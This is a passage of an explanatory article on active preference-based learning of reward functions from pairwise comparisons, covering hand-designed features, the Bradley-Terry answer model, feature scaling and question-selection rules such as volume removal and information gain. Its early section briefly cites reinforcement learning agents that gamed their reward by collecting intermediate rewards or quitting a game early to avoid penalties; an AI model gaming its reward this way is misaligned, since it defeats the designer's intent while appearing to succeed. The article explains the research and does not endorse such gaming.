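# Hand-Designed Features in Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions

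## How does a machine learn a reward function from comparisons?

Active preference-based reward learning is a method for finding out what a person wants a machine to do by asking them to compare examples. The person sees two short stretches of behaviour from the machine, usually a robot or a simulated car, and picks the better one. From a series of these answers, an algorithm works out a reward function, which is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person wants more. The method is called "active" because the algorithm chooses each pair to make the answer as informative as possible, instead of drawing pairs at random.

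In the best-known version of the method, which roboticists have developed since 2017, an engineer first writes formulas for a handful of measurable quantities, called hand-designed features, such as a car's speed or its distance to the nearest other car. The person's answers then determine only how much each feature counts. This keeps the learning problem small, so the machine can learn a lot from a few dozen answers, but it can't learn about any quantity the engineer left out.

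### Why ask for comparisons at all

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") improves by trial and error, and its goal is usually specified by a reward function. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, so any mismatch between the function and the designer's intent shows up in that behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid penalties.

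Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why reward functions are hard to write. A driver wants to keep a safe following distance, stay away from the kerb and from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, avoid changing lanes too often, and perhaps keep to the middle lane. These goals are easy to list, but a reward function must specify exactly how to trade them off against each other. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could specify those trade-offs. They reported that, in practice, engineers tweak the function by hand until it produces the desired behaviour.

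Asking people to score behaviour has a similar problem. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on preference learning gives the example of rating a robot's grasp from 0 to 10. Most people could give a number, but few could explain why they chose 6 rather than 7, and they would have to apply the scale consistently over hundreds of grasps.

People can also show a robot what to do, provided they can operate it. An arm with seven joints typically has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, points out that people cannot coordinate all seven at once. Cars are easier to operate, but a demonstration records how somebody drives, which may differ from how they would like the car to drive. Sadigh adds that the most informative demonstrations often come from unusual situations, which an algorithm cannot stage on a real road. The demonstrator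 would have to work by remote control in a simulator.

Comparing two finished behaviours is much easier for a person than demonstrating one or rating it, because it takes no skill at the controls and no numerical scale. The Stanford AI Lab notes that psychologists have found people fairly reliable at comparisons when there are few options. However, a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a full demonstration can carry far more. The method therefore has to learn as much as it can from each choice, which it does largely by assuming that the reward has a simple form.

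### The reward as a weighted sum

People compare trajectories. A trajectory, written ξ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour. For a car, the states include the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and the actions are steering and acceleration. In a preference query, a person sees two or more trajectories and chooses the best. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) defines the query for any number of trajectories, though pairs are most common. In Sadigh's formulation, both trajectories in a pair start from the same state and the surrounding cars move identically, so the two differ only because of what the car being judged does.

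A feature is a number that a formula yields for a state or for a whole trajectory. The feature map φ turns a trajectory into its list of d feature values, φ(ξ), and a matching list of d weights, w, holds the importance of each. The reward is then the weighted sum

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_d φ_d(ξ).

A positive weight marks a feature the person wants more of, a negative weight one they want less of, and a weight of zero one they do not care about. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for this kind of learning, makes the benefit plain: the designer supplies φ, so the algorithm has only w left to learn. Without the assumption, the unknown would be an arbitrary function over every possible trajectory. With four features it is four numbers. (A neural network can take the place of the weighted sum, but it usually needs many more answers.)

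If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B and the choice follows the reward, then w·φ(A) > w·φ(B), or equivalently w·ψ > 0, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) observe in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that, when choices follow the reward, the sign of w·ψ is enough to determine the answer for any pair.

Every possible w is a point in a d-dimensional space. The equation w·ψ = 0 describes a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to ψ, and a preference for A means that the true w lies on one side of it. Each new query adds a boundary at another angle, and the region consistent with all the answers shrinks.

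### Allowing for mistakes

Real people hesitate, misjudge and contradict themselves. A rule that threw away everything on the wrong side of the boundary after every answer would sooner or later throw away the truth. The standard remedy is to treat the answer as random, with the better trajectory more likely to win. Sadigh gives each trajectory a strength of exp(R(ξ)) and makes the probability of a choice proportional to strength:

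P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), and since R(A) − R(B) = w·ψ, this becomes

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 0.73, and a gap of 3 to 0.95.

The formula is much older than its use in robotics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the version for any number of options from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford slide set, uses the Bradley–Terry name and adds that with a linear reward, the model is logistic regression on feature differences. Logistic regression is the ordinary statistical method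 for yes-or-no outcomes.

The answer depends on the trajectories only through ψ, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. More importantly, if A and B have the same value on a feature, its entry in ψ is zero and its weight drops out of the formula. For example, a person's choice between two cars traveling at the same speed gives no direct evidence of how much they care about speed.

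The model also assumes that people often make mistakes when two trajectories are nearly tied and rarely do when one is far better. It does not fit a person who presses the wrong button every tenth time, however obvious the answer.

### Why the weights have a maximum length

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank trajectories, so the weights (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) give the same ranking. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore restrict w to a length of at most 1, written ‖w‖ ≤ 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) imposes the same limit "for uniqueness". The limit stops w from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't make w unique, because a ball of radius 1 still contains many vectors that point the same way, including the two above. Only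 the direction of w affects the ranking, so researchers grade a learned w by its alignment score, the cosine of the angle between it and the true w, which is 1 for a perfect match.

The length of w is irrelevant only if the person never errs. In the noisy model, a longer w widens every gap in reward, so the model predicts more consistent answers. If some w gives a pair of trajectories a gap of 0.6, the model predicts that the person will choose the better one 65 per cent of the time. Multiplying w by ten raises the gap to 6 and the predicted rate to 99.8 per cent. Limiting the length of w therefore also makes an assumption about how decisive people are, and the strength of that assumption depends on the units in which the engineer measures the features.

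### One answer, worked through

The algorithm starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w before any answers have come in. Sadigh's prior is uniform over the unit ball, the set of all w with length at most 1. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every w by the probability which that w gave to the answer, and then rescales so that the total is 1:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) · p(w).

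The result is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next question.

Suppose two features describe a car's trajectory, speed and distance to other cars, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Trajectory A is fast and close to the traffic, with φ(A) = (0.9, 0.2). Trajectory B is slower and keeps its distance, with φ(B) = (0.5, 0.8). The difference is ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) = (0.4, −0.6). For simplicity, suppose only three weight vectors are possible, all equally likely: (1, 0) for a person who cares only about speed, (0, 1) for one who cares only about distance, and (0.6, 0.8) for one who cares about both. The person picks B.

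| Candidate w | w·ψ | P(B preferred) | Prior × P(B preferred) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.401 | 0.134 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.24 | 0.560 | 0.187 | 0.35 |
| (0, 1) | −0.60 | 0.646 | 0.215 | 0.40 |

Dividing each product in the fourth column by their total, 0.536, gives the posterior. The probability of the speed-only candidate has fallen only modestly, from 0.33 to 0.25. If the algorithm had treated the person's answer as certain to be correct, that probability would have dropped to zero and the other two would have risen to one half each.

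B has the higher reward whenever 0.6w₂ exceeds 0.4w₁, that is, whenever the weight on distance is more than two-thirds of the weight on speed (taking both as positive). A single comparison therefore tests one trade-off between features and doesn't measure any weight by itself.

The answer to a second query can shift the posterior in the opposite direction. Suppose the person now sees C = (0.9, 0.5) and D = (0.3, 0.7) and picks C, giving up a little distance for a lot of speed. The new ψ is (0.6, −0.2), and the same calculation gives a posterior of about 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, in the order of the table. The mixed candidate now has the highest probability for the first time, although neither answer alone favoured it most.

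With a real robot, w varies continuously, and the posterior has no simple formula. Sadigh's algorithm represents it by a sample of weight vectors drawn with a Metropolis procedure, a random walk through the ball that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 vectors at a time and use their mean as the estimate of w. To speed up the sampling, both works replace the answer model with a cruder one, which gives w a factor of 1 if it agrees with the answer and exp(−|w·ψ|) if it disagrees. For the first question above, the cruder model still gives the speed-only candidate a probability of 0.25, but it gives the other two just over 0.37 each.

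### Where the method came from

The linear reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for the problem and used a linear approximation of the reward where there were too many states for a table. The main difficulty they identified is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour. Abbeel and Ng also used a linear reward, with features such as whether the car has just hit another or is driving in the middle lane, and avoided this ambiguity. If the reward is w·φ, an agent's expected total reward depends only on its expected total of each feature. An agent that matches the expert's feature totals will therefore do about as well as the expert whatever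 w is, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify w correctly.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011, one by Cheng and colleagues and the other by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. The second paper was written with swarms of small robots in mind. An expert can hardly demonstrate one robot's part in the group's behaviour, so the expert ranked behaviours instead. The method already scored behaviours by a weighted sum of features, which came from an algorithm rather than an engineer. The algorithm sorted the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into clusters, and each feature was the share of time the robot spent in one cluster. In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers added active selection of the next behaviour to show, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent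 policy (a rule for choosing actions) on two test problems. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked experts to compare pairs of short trajectories from a common starting state, but used the answers to infer the expert's preferred policy rather than a reward function. The robotics line of work begins with Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), who combined trajectory queries with the linear reward of inverse reinforcement learning in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their algorithm also generated new pairs of trajectories from scratch. In simulated driving, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not generate them. The core mathematics has hardly changed since. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021)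 keeps the same answer model and Bayesian update while focusing on the features themselves, and *CRED* (2026) still starts from R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) with a uniform prior over the weights.

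## What do hand-designed features look like, and how do they enter the reward?

A person's answers change only the weights, so an engineer has to define the rest of the reward before the first question. In the field's standard experiments, the engineer writes three to ten short formulas. One often reused set comes from the Driver simulator, where the car being judged shares a flat three-lane road with one other car that follows a fixed path.

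### Four features for a simulated car

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* uses four hand-designed features on this road, for lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) and *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restate them, and the table combines their formulas. In the formulas, d is the distance from the car to the nearest lane centre, v is its speed, θ is its heading, and Δx and Δy are the gaps to the other car across and along the road.

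| Feature | Value at one moment | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30d²) | the car is near the middle of a lane |
| Speed | (v − 1)² | the speed is far from 1 |
| Heading | sin θ | the car points straight down the road |
| Collision avoidance | exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)) | the other car is close |

The lane feature is a bell curve that equals 1 at a lane centre and falls off slowly at first. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* counts a car as in a lane when it is within 0.08 of the centre, and at that distance the feature is still 0.83. At a distance of 0.3, well outside any lane, it is 0.07. The feature depends only on the distance to the nearest centre, so it has the same value at the centre of all three lanes, and no weight on it can express a preference for the right-hand one.

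The speed feature, (v − 1)², is 0 at a speed of 1, 0.01 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5, so small departures from 1 count for very little. The engineer has also fixed the ideal speed, since no weight on this feature will make 0.8 the best value.

A car driving straight down the road has a heading θ of 90 degrees in these coordinates, where sin θ reaches its maximum of 1. Turning 5 degrees away lowers sin θ by only 0.004, and turning 30 degrees lowers it by 0.13, so gentle steering barely changes this feature.

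The constants 7 and 3 make the collision feature fall off more slowly with distance along the road than across it. A car 0.3 to the side gives a value of 0.53, while a car 0.3 ahead gives 0.76. A car ahead must be about one and a half times as far away as a car alongside to give the same value.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* prints the lane formula without the minus sign, and so does *Information Directed Reward Learning*. This is almost certainly a misprint. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), defines the feature as the average of exp(−30d²), and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* has the minus sign too. Without it, the feature would be 1 at a lane centre and about 15 at a distance of 0.3, so it would measure straying from the lane. (*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* has a slip of its own in the collision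 formula, where a bracket closes too early and leaves 3Δy² outside the exponential. *Information Directed Reward Learning* puts both distances inside.)

All four features are nonlinear functions of the car's position, speed or heading. The answer model and the Bayesian update only require the reward to be linear in the weights, so an engineer can build bell curves, parabolas and thresholds into φ without changing the learning algorithm. The person's answers don't change the constants inside the formulas, such as the 30 in the lane feature, which the engineer sets by hand.

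### Other tasks, other lists

Bıyık and Sadigh wrote feature sets for several other simulated tasks in 2018:

| Task | Features |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: land a spacecraft on a pad | final heading angle; final distance to the pad; total rotation; path length; final vertical speed; flight duration |
| Tosser: throw an object towards two baskets | maximum horizontal range; maximum altitude; sum of angular displacements, which measures tumbling; final distance to the closest basket |
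| Mountain Car: drive an underpowered car up to a flag | maximum range in each direction (two features); time to reach the flag |
| Swimmer: move a jointed body through fluid | horizontal displacement; vertical displacement; total distance travelled |

Designers can choose different features for the same task. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes Lunar Lander's default reward, which is also a weighted sum but has eight features instead of six.

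Features need not be physical measurements. For a robot arm that serves drinks, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* uses separate features for orange juice, water and milk, each equal to 1 if the robot picks that drink and 0 otherwise. Since each drink has its own weight, the reward can rank the three in any order. With a single feature that numbered the drinks 1, 2 and 3, drink 2 would always fall between the other two.

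### One moment at a time, or the whole trajectory

The driving formulas give a value for each moment, while a query compares whole trajectories. *APReL* describes two ways to bridge the gap. The engineer can define features φ(s, a) of a single state and action and add them up along the trajectory:

R(ξ) = Σ w·φ(s, a) = w·Σ φ(s, a) = w·Φ(ξ).

The weights factor out of the sum, so the total is again a weighted sum of d numbers. (*APReL* writes Φ for the trajectory's totals, which were written φ(ξ) in the earlier formulas.) The engineer can also define Φ directly, and Φ can then treat different time steps differently. Half of the lander's features are defined this way: its final heading angle, final distance to the pad and final vertical speed depend only on the last state. The tossed object's maximum altitude depends on the state in which the object is highest.

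Choosing between a feature's average and its maximum can reverse a ranking. Suppose one car keeps a steady distance from the traffic, with a collision feature of 0.2 at each of ten time steps. Another stays well clear for nine steps, at 0.05, and then nearly hits somebody, at 0.95. The averages are 0.20 and 0.14, so the second drive looks safer, but the maxima are 0.20 and 0.95, which make the first look far safer. The average can't capture the preference of a person who minds near misses more than steady proximity, because it doesn't preserve the peak. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* extends Driver to ten features, and one of the six additions is the smallest distance to the other car, alongside the average. Three others record which lane the car ends up in, so the reward can include a preference for a particular lane, which the original lane feature leaves out.

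When every trajectory has the same length, summing a feature over the trajectory and averaging it differ only by a constant factor. In the version of Driver in *Information Directed Reward Learning*, each drive lasts 50 steps, so the sum is 50 times the average. When lengths vary, as with the lander's flights, the sum also grows with duration, so a feature meant to measure tilt or speed partly measures time in the air.

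### Fixing the signs in advance

With the uniform prior over the unit ball, each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the algorithm starts out giving equal probability to people who like collisions and people who dislike them. An engineer who is sure of a weight's sign can constrain it in advance, as *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* does by restricting all the weights to be nonnegative.

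Four weights can have 16 combinations of signs, and requiring nonnegative weights leaves only one. This removes fifteen-sixteenths of the uniform prior, as much as four answers would if each gave a full bit of information. But the engineer then has to write every feature so that higher values are better. The speed feature, for example, has to enter as −(v − 1)², because a nonnegative weight on (v − 1)² could never reward driving at speed 1. Sign errors also become more serious. If the lane feature really lacked its minus sign, a learner with free signs could partly compensate with a negative weight, but one restricted to nonnegative weights could at best ignore lanes.

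### Why the units matter

If an engineer multiplies the speed numbers by ten, dividing the speed weight by ten gives exactly the same reward. But the prior and the limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 do not rescale to match, so changing a feature's units alters what the algorithm assumes about people.

In the earlier example, the two features, speed and distance to other cars, each range from 0 to 1. Before any answers, the uniform prior gives a probability of one half that speed has the larger weight in absolute size. If the engineer multiplies the speed feature by ten, a weight of w₁ on the new scale is equivalent to 10w₁ on the old one, so speed matters more whenever 10|w₁| > |w₂|. Under the same prior, the probability of that is (2/π)·arctan(10), or about 94 per cent. The algorithm now in effect assumes, before anyone has answered a question, that most people care mainly about speed.

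The new scale also changes the assumed error rate. In the earlier query, where drive A was faster and drive B kept a greater distance, ψ changes from (0.4, −0.6) to (4, −0.6).

| | Original scale | Speed × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with w = (1, 0), speed only, picks A | 60% | 98% |
| Someone with w = (0, 1), distance only, picks B | 65% | 65% |
| Highest rate at which any allowed w picks its favourite | 67% | 98% |
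| Posterior for w = (1, 0) after the person picks B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Posterior for w = (0, 1) after the person picks B | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The last two rows use the same three candidates as before. After rescaling, picking B nearly rules out the speed-only candidate. Under the model, a person who cares only about speed would now almost never pick the slower car by mistake, while a person who cares only about distance would still choose wrongly about a third of the time.

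The usual remedy is to normalise the features. *Asking Easy Questions* rescales each feature to have unit variance when the robot takes uniformly random actions. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* divides each driving feature by a fixed constant: 0.42 for speed, 0.061 for heading and 0.0032 for jerk (how abruptly the car's speed changes). This multiplies speed by about 2.4, heading by about 16 and jerk by more than 300.

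Normalising the features makes the engineer's choice of units irrelevant, but the answer model still assumes how often people choose the worse drive. If the features have unit variance and are uncorrelated, and w has length 1, the rewards of two random drives typically differ by about √2 (1.4). At that gap, the model predicts that people choose the better drive 80 per cent of the time, a figure that comes from the normalisation rather than from measurement. Random actions are also an odd basis for normalising, because a feature that hardly varies under random steering may vary a great deal among the drives a person would consider.

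An appendix to *Asking Easy Questions* replaces R(ξ) with βR(ξ), where β is a "temperature" that sets how noisy the person's choices are, and suggests that learning β along with the weights can make features easier to design. This is only a partial fix because a single β scales all the features together, so it can correct the overall error rate but not an imbalance between features such as speed and distance.

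Scale is also a problem for people who set weights by hand. The default weights in Lunar Lander differ so much in size that setting them all equal doesn't work. Muslimani and colleagues gave the game's eight features to 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and asked them to tune the weights to match an expert's preferences. Five of them saw only the total reward for each example trajectory. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of trials. The other six also saw a score for agreement with the expert. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials. The groups were small, but choosing weights was hard even though all 11 practitioners held advanced degrees and had a complete list of features.

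### Ten people, two tasks

Bıyık and Sadigh tested the features with ten participants in 2018. Each participant answered 150 queries about driving and 150 about tossing, which an algorithm generated in batches of ten. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds that the participants were aged 18 to 53 and had never used either simulation.

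In the driving task, the learned weights were very similar across participants, though two differed somewhat on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and would accept them to keep up speed. The posterior was also less certain for these two. Bıyık and Sadigh found that about 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving.

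In the tossing task, participants fell into four groups. The first wanted the object to land in the far, green basket, but thought the near, red one was better than a miss. The second group, three people, preferred the red basket. The third wanted the green basket, like the first, but preferred throwing too far to landing in the red one, since a long throw was at least an attempt at green. The fourth had preferences similar to the first group's, but its weights were much less certain because its members did not know how to judge throws that fell between the baskets. Reasonable convergence took about 100 queries.

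None of the four tossing features identifies a basket. The distance to the closest basket is zero in either basket, so on its own it can't distinguish people who want green from those who want red. The maximum range can, because the green basket is further away, so a positive weight on range favours green and a negative weight favours red. With only nonnegative weights, the learner would have had trouble representing people who want red, though an engineer might well have assumed that everyone would prefer a longer throw.

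The study shows that four well-chosen numbers can capture real differences between people. It is weaker evidence that 70 or 100 answers are enough, because Bıyık and colleagues judged convergence qualitatively, by looking at the behaviour that the learned weights produced, as they say in the 2024 version. In the driving test, they fixed the speed and let the system optimise only the steering, so the test could not reveal a badly learned trade-off between speed and safety. They had also told participants that the goal was safe and efficient driving, which may account for some of the agreement, since answers varied more in the tossing task, where people were free to choose a basket.

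Later studies steered participants more directly. *Asking Easy Questions* had them rank the features, described in plain language, before the first query, and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* told them which five factors to attend to. Both did so to encourage consistent answers, but this also made participants less likely to judge the robot by something outside φ. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how often people do that without such guidance.

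### From working assumption to software interface

Bıyık and Sadigh saw handcrafted features as temporary. Their 2018 paper and its 2024 version both end with a plan to learn the feature transformations along with the preferences.

The *APReL* library builds in this assumption. To use it on a new task, a researcher has to supply a simulation environment and a function that maps a sequence of states and actions to a vector of features. All five of the library's rules for choosing queries work on that vector. A footnote describes the linear reward as a common assumption that keeps Bayesian learning tractable, and mentions work on extending the library to more expressive rewards.

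The Stanford AI Lab post on the 2018 work goes further and calls the assumption "pretty mild", because the features could be the outputs of a neural network. This reasonably supports linearity, since a weighted sum of rich enough features can represent almost anything, but it does little to justify a four-item list written by hand. Muslimani and colleagues, whose practitioners tuned the lander's eight weights, state in a footnote the stronger assumption that the given features are sufficient to represent the objective.

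## How does the learner choose its next question?

People tire of answering questions, and a badly chosen question teaches the algorithm almost nothing. If two drives have the same value on every feature, for instance, ψ is zero and the answer leaves the posterior exactly as it was. The algorithm therefore scores many possible questions before each round and shows the person the one with the highest score. A round has five steps:

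1. Draw a sample of weight vectors, typically 1,000, from the current posterior.
2. Take a candidate pair of trajectories, compute the features of each, and subtract to get ψ.
3. For each sampled w, compute the probability of each answer from 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).
4. Combine these probabilities into one score for the pair.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other pairs, show the person the best one, and update the posterior with the answer.

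The two most common scoring rules, volume removal and information gain, differ only in step 4. In both, the trajectories affect the score only through ψ, which Biyik and colleagues say "sufficiently characterizes" what a query can reveal. Two pairs of trajectories with the same ψ get the same score even if they look nothing alike, and a preference about something outside the feature list can't affect any score.

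Each round looks only one question ahead. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution.

### Each answer as a cut

Each answer puts the true w on one side of the boundary w·ψ = 0. With two features, the direction of w is an angle on a circle, and if people never made mistakes, the first answer would rule out half the circle. A second question whose boundary ran through the middle of the remaining half would halve it again. Ten questions chosen this way would narrow the direction to 360/1,024 degrees, about a third of a degree.

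Random questions narrow the range of possible directions quickly at first, then slowly. Once only 10 degrees remain, a boundary at a random angle passes through that range one time in 18. In the other 17 cases, the algorithm could have predicted the answer.

The best-placed cuts are also the hardest questions for the person to answer. If the boundary runs through the middle of a 10-degree wedge, the true w lies within 5 degrees of it, so the gap in reward is at most sin 5°, or 0.087, times the length of ψ. In the earlier example with drives A and B, ψ had a length of 0.72. At that length, the model predicts that the person would choose the better drive at most 52 per cent of the time. If ψ were ten times as long, the limit would be 65 per cent. A good scoring rule therefore has to account for the length of ψ as well as where the boundary falls.

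*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes this whole family of methods as ways of removing hypotheses. It reports that false answers can badly damage these methods because the methods have no specific protection against them.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method chooses questions by volume removal. The amount of probability an answer removes is one minus the sum of the products in Bayes' rule before rescaling. In the earlier example, the products added up to 0.536 after the person picked B, so that answer removed 0.464 of the probability. Picking A would have removed 0.536.

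The algorithm doesn't know the answer in advance, so it scores the question by the smaller of the two amounts, here 0.464. Bıyık and Sadigh write the search as

maximise min{ E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] },

where E is the average over the sampled weights. The two amounts always add up to 1, so no question can score more than 0.5.

Sadigh and colleagues generated the trajectories instead of picking them from a stock of recordings. The simulator is deterministic, so the starting state, the other cars' actions and two lists of controls fully determine both drives. The algorithm adjusts these inputs with a quasi-Newton method, which climbs using the slope and an estimate of the curvature, until the score stops rising. Since the simulator computes each drive from its controls, the drives in every question obey the car's dynamics. The search space grows quickly, though.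 Two drives of five steps, with two controls per step, already take 20 numbers plus the starting state.

Volume removal is submodular, which means that a question removes no more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. Sadigh and colleagues used this property to prove that a learner that looks only one question ahead removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With about three times as many questions, for example, it removes at least 95 per cent as much volume. The proof assumes that sampling the weights introduces no errors and that the hill-climbing always finds the best question.

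That last assumption often fails. In Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 simulations, the one-question-at-a-time method needed the fewest questions in an artificial system whose controls were the features themselves. It did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, probably because the hill-climbing stopped at a poor local maximum. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* reports that the human participants in a driving study by Sadigh and colleagues ended up with similar reward functions.

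### Why showing the same drive twice gets the top score

*Asking Easy Questions* identifies a basic flaw in volume removal, which gives the highest possible score to a question whose options are all identical. The proof uses the expected volume removed instead of the minimum, so it covers questions with any number of options, K.

Let p̄ₖ be the probability that the person picks option k, averaged over the sampled weights. These averages add up to 1. The person picks option k with probability p̄ₖ, and that answer removes 1 − p̄ₖ of the volume, so the expected amount removed is

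Σ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) = 1 − Σ p̄ₖ².

If K numbers add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/K. The score therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/K. When all the options are the same trajectory, they have equal rewards under every w, so the person picks each with probability 1/K and the score reaches its limit. For a pair, that limit is 0.5, and the smaller-amount version gives 0.5 as well. (The printed proof averages over w after squaring instead of before. Read that way, a question that splits the candidates perfectly would score 0, which contradicts an example in the same paper.)

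The guarantee does not prevent this, because it only concerns volume. An algorithm that showed the same drive twice in every round would learn nothing, yet it would remove half the remaining volume each time, which is as much as any strategy can remove.

The flaw comes from the logistic answer model. Under the cruder model that speeds up the sampling, every w gets a factor of 1 when ψ is zero, so an identical pair removes no volume. *Asking Easy Questions* argues that volume removal works in practice with the logistic model because the hill-climbing tends to stop at a lower peak, where the question may be more useful than the one at the highest peak.

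Even when the options differ, they may be almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but hardly anyone could give one reliably.

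### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* proposes replacing volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about w, measured in bits. The paper rewrites it as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy. For a question with two answers, of probability p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. E[H(answer | w)] is the human's uncertainty, or how undecided the person would be on average if their weights w were known. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

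The table compares the two rules on three questions. The middle row is the earlier question about drives A and B, with the same three equally likely candidates. In the last row, half the candidates predict one option with certainty and half predict the other with certainty.

| Question | Expected volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Human's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
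| The same drive twice | 0.500 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Drive A or drive B | 0.497 | 0.996 bits | 0.966 bits | 0.030 bits |
| A clean split | 0.500 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Volume removal gives the useless question and the perfect one the same score, because it uses only the average prediction, which is one half in both cases. It also gives the middle question nearly the maximum score, although the answer provides only 0.03 bits of information. Information gain subtracts the human's uncertainty about the answer, so it ranks the three questions correctly.

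The middle question scores badly because ψ is short, which makes the two answers almost equally likely under all three candidates. The engineer's choice of units also matters here. If the speed feature were ten times larger, the same two drives, shown to the same person, would yield 0.29 bits, almost ten times as much, and the algorithm would tend to favour questions about speed.

Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal and is also submodular, so it has a similar guarantee for asking one question at a time. If the algorithm chooses from a finite set of questions and asks log(1/ε) times as many as the best sequence contains, it gets at least 1 − ε times as much information as that sequence.

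Measuring each question's information gain in bits also gives a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the algorithm subtracts this from the information gain. It should stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. *Asking Easy Questions* tests a penalty that is lower when one feature differs much more than the others, since such questions may be easier to interpret.

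### Do people find the questions easier?

*Asking Easy Questions* tests both rules on simulated people with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. It uses four tasks: Driver, Tosser, a robot arm reaching past obstacles, and an artificial linear system. For each task, the algorithm chose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated by random actions. Information gain came closer to the true weights with fewer questions than volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not the people could also answer "About Equal". With information gain, the simulated people made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially in the early rounds, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

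These simulated people answered according to the same features and formula that the algorithm used to choose its questions. The results therefore show that information gain works better when the answer model is right, but a real person may not fit that model.

The user study had 15 participants for the two simulated tasks, Driver and Tosser, and 12 for a task on a real Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants rated information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal more often produced options they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks.

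At the end of those two tasks, participants compared the behaviours produced by the two sets of learned weights and significantly preferred the one from information gain. This is better evidence than the alignment score in the simulations, because participants judged behaviour. But the study didn't include random questions, so it can't show how much active selection helped.

### Choosing ten questions at once

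Generating each question separately is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79.2 seconds per question on the driving task. At that rate, the 150 driving questions in their user study would have kept each participant waiting for more than three hours.

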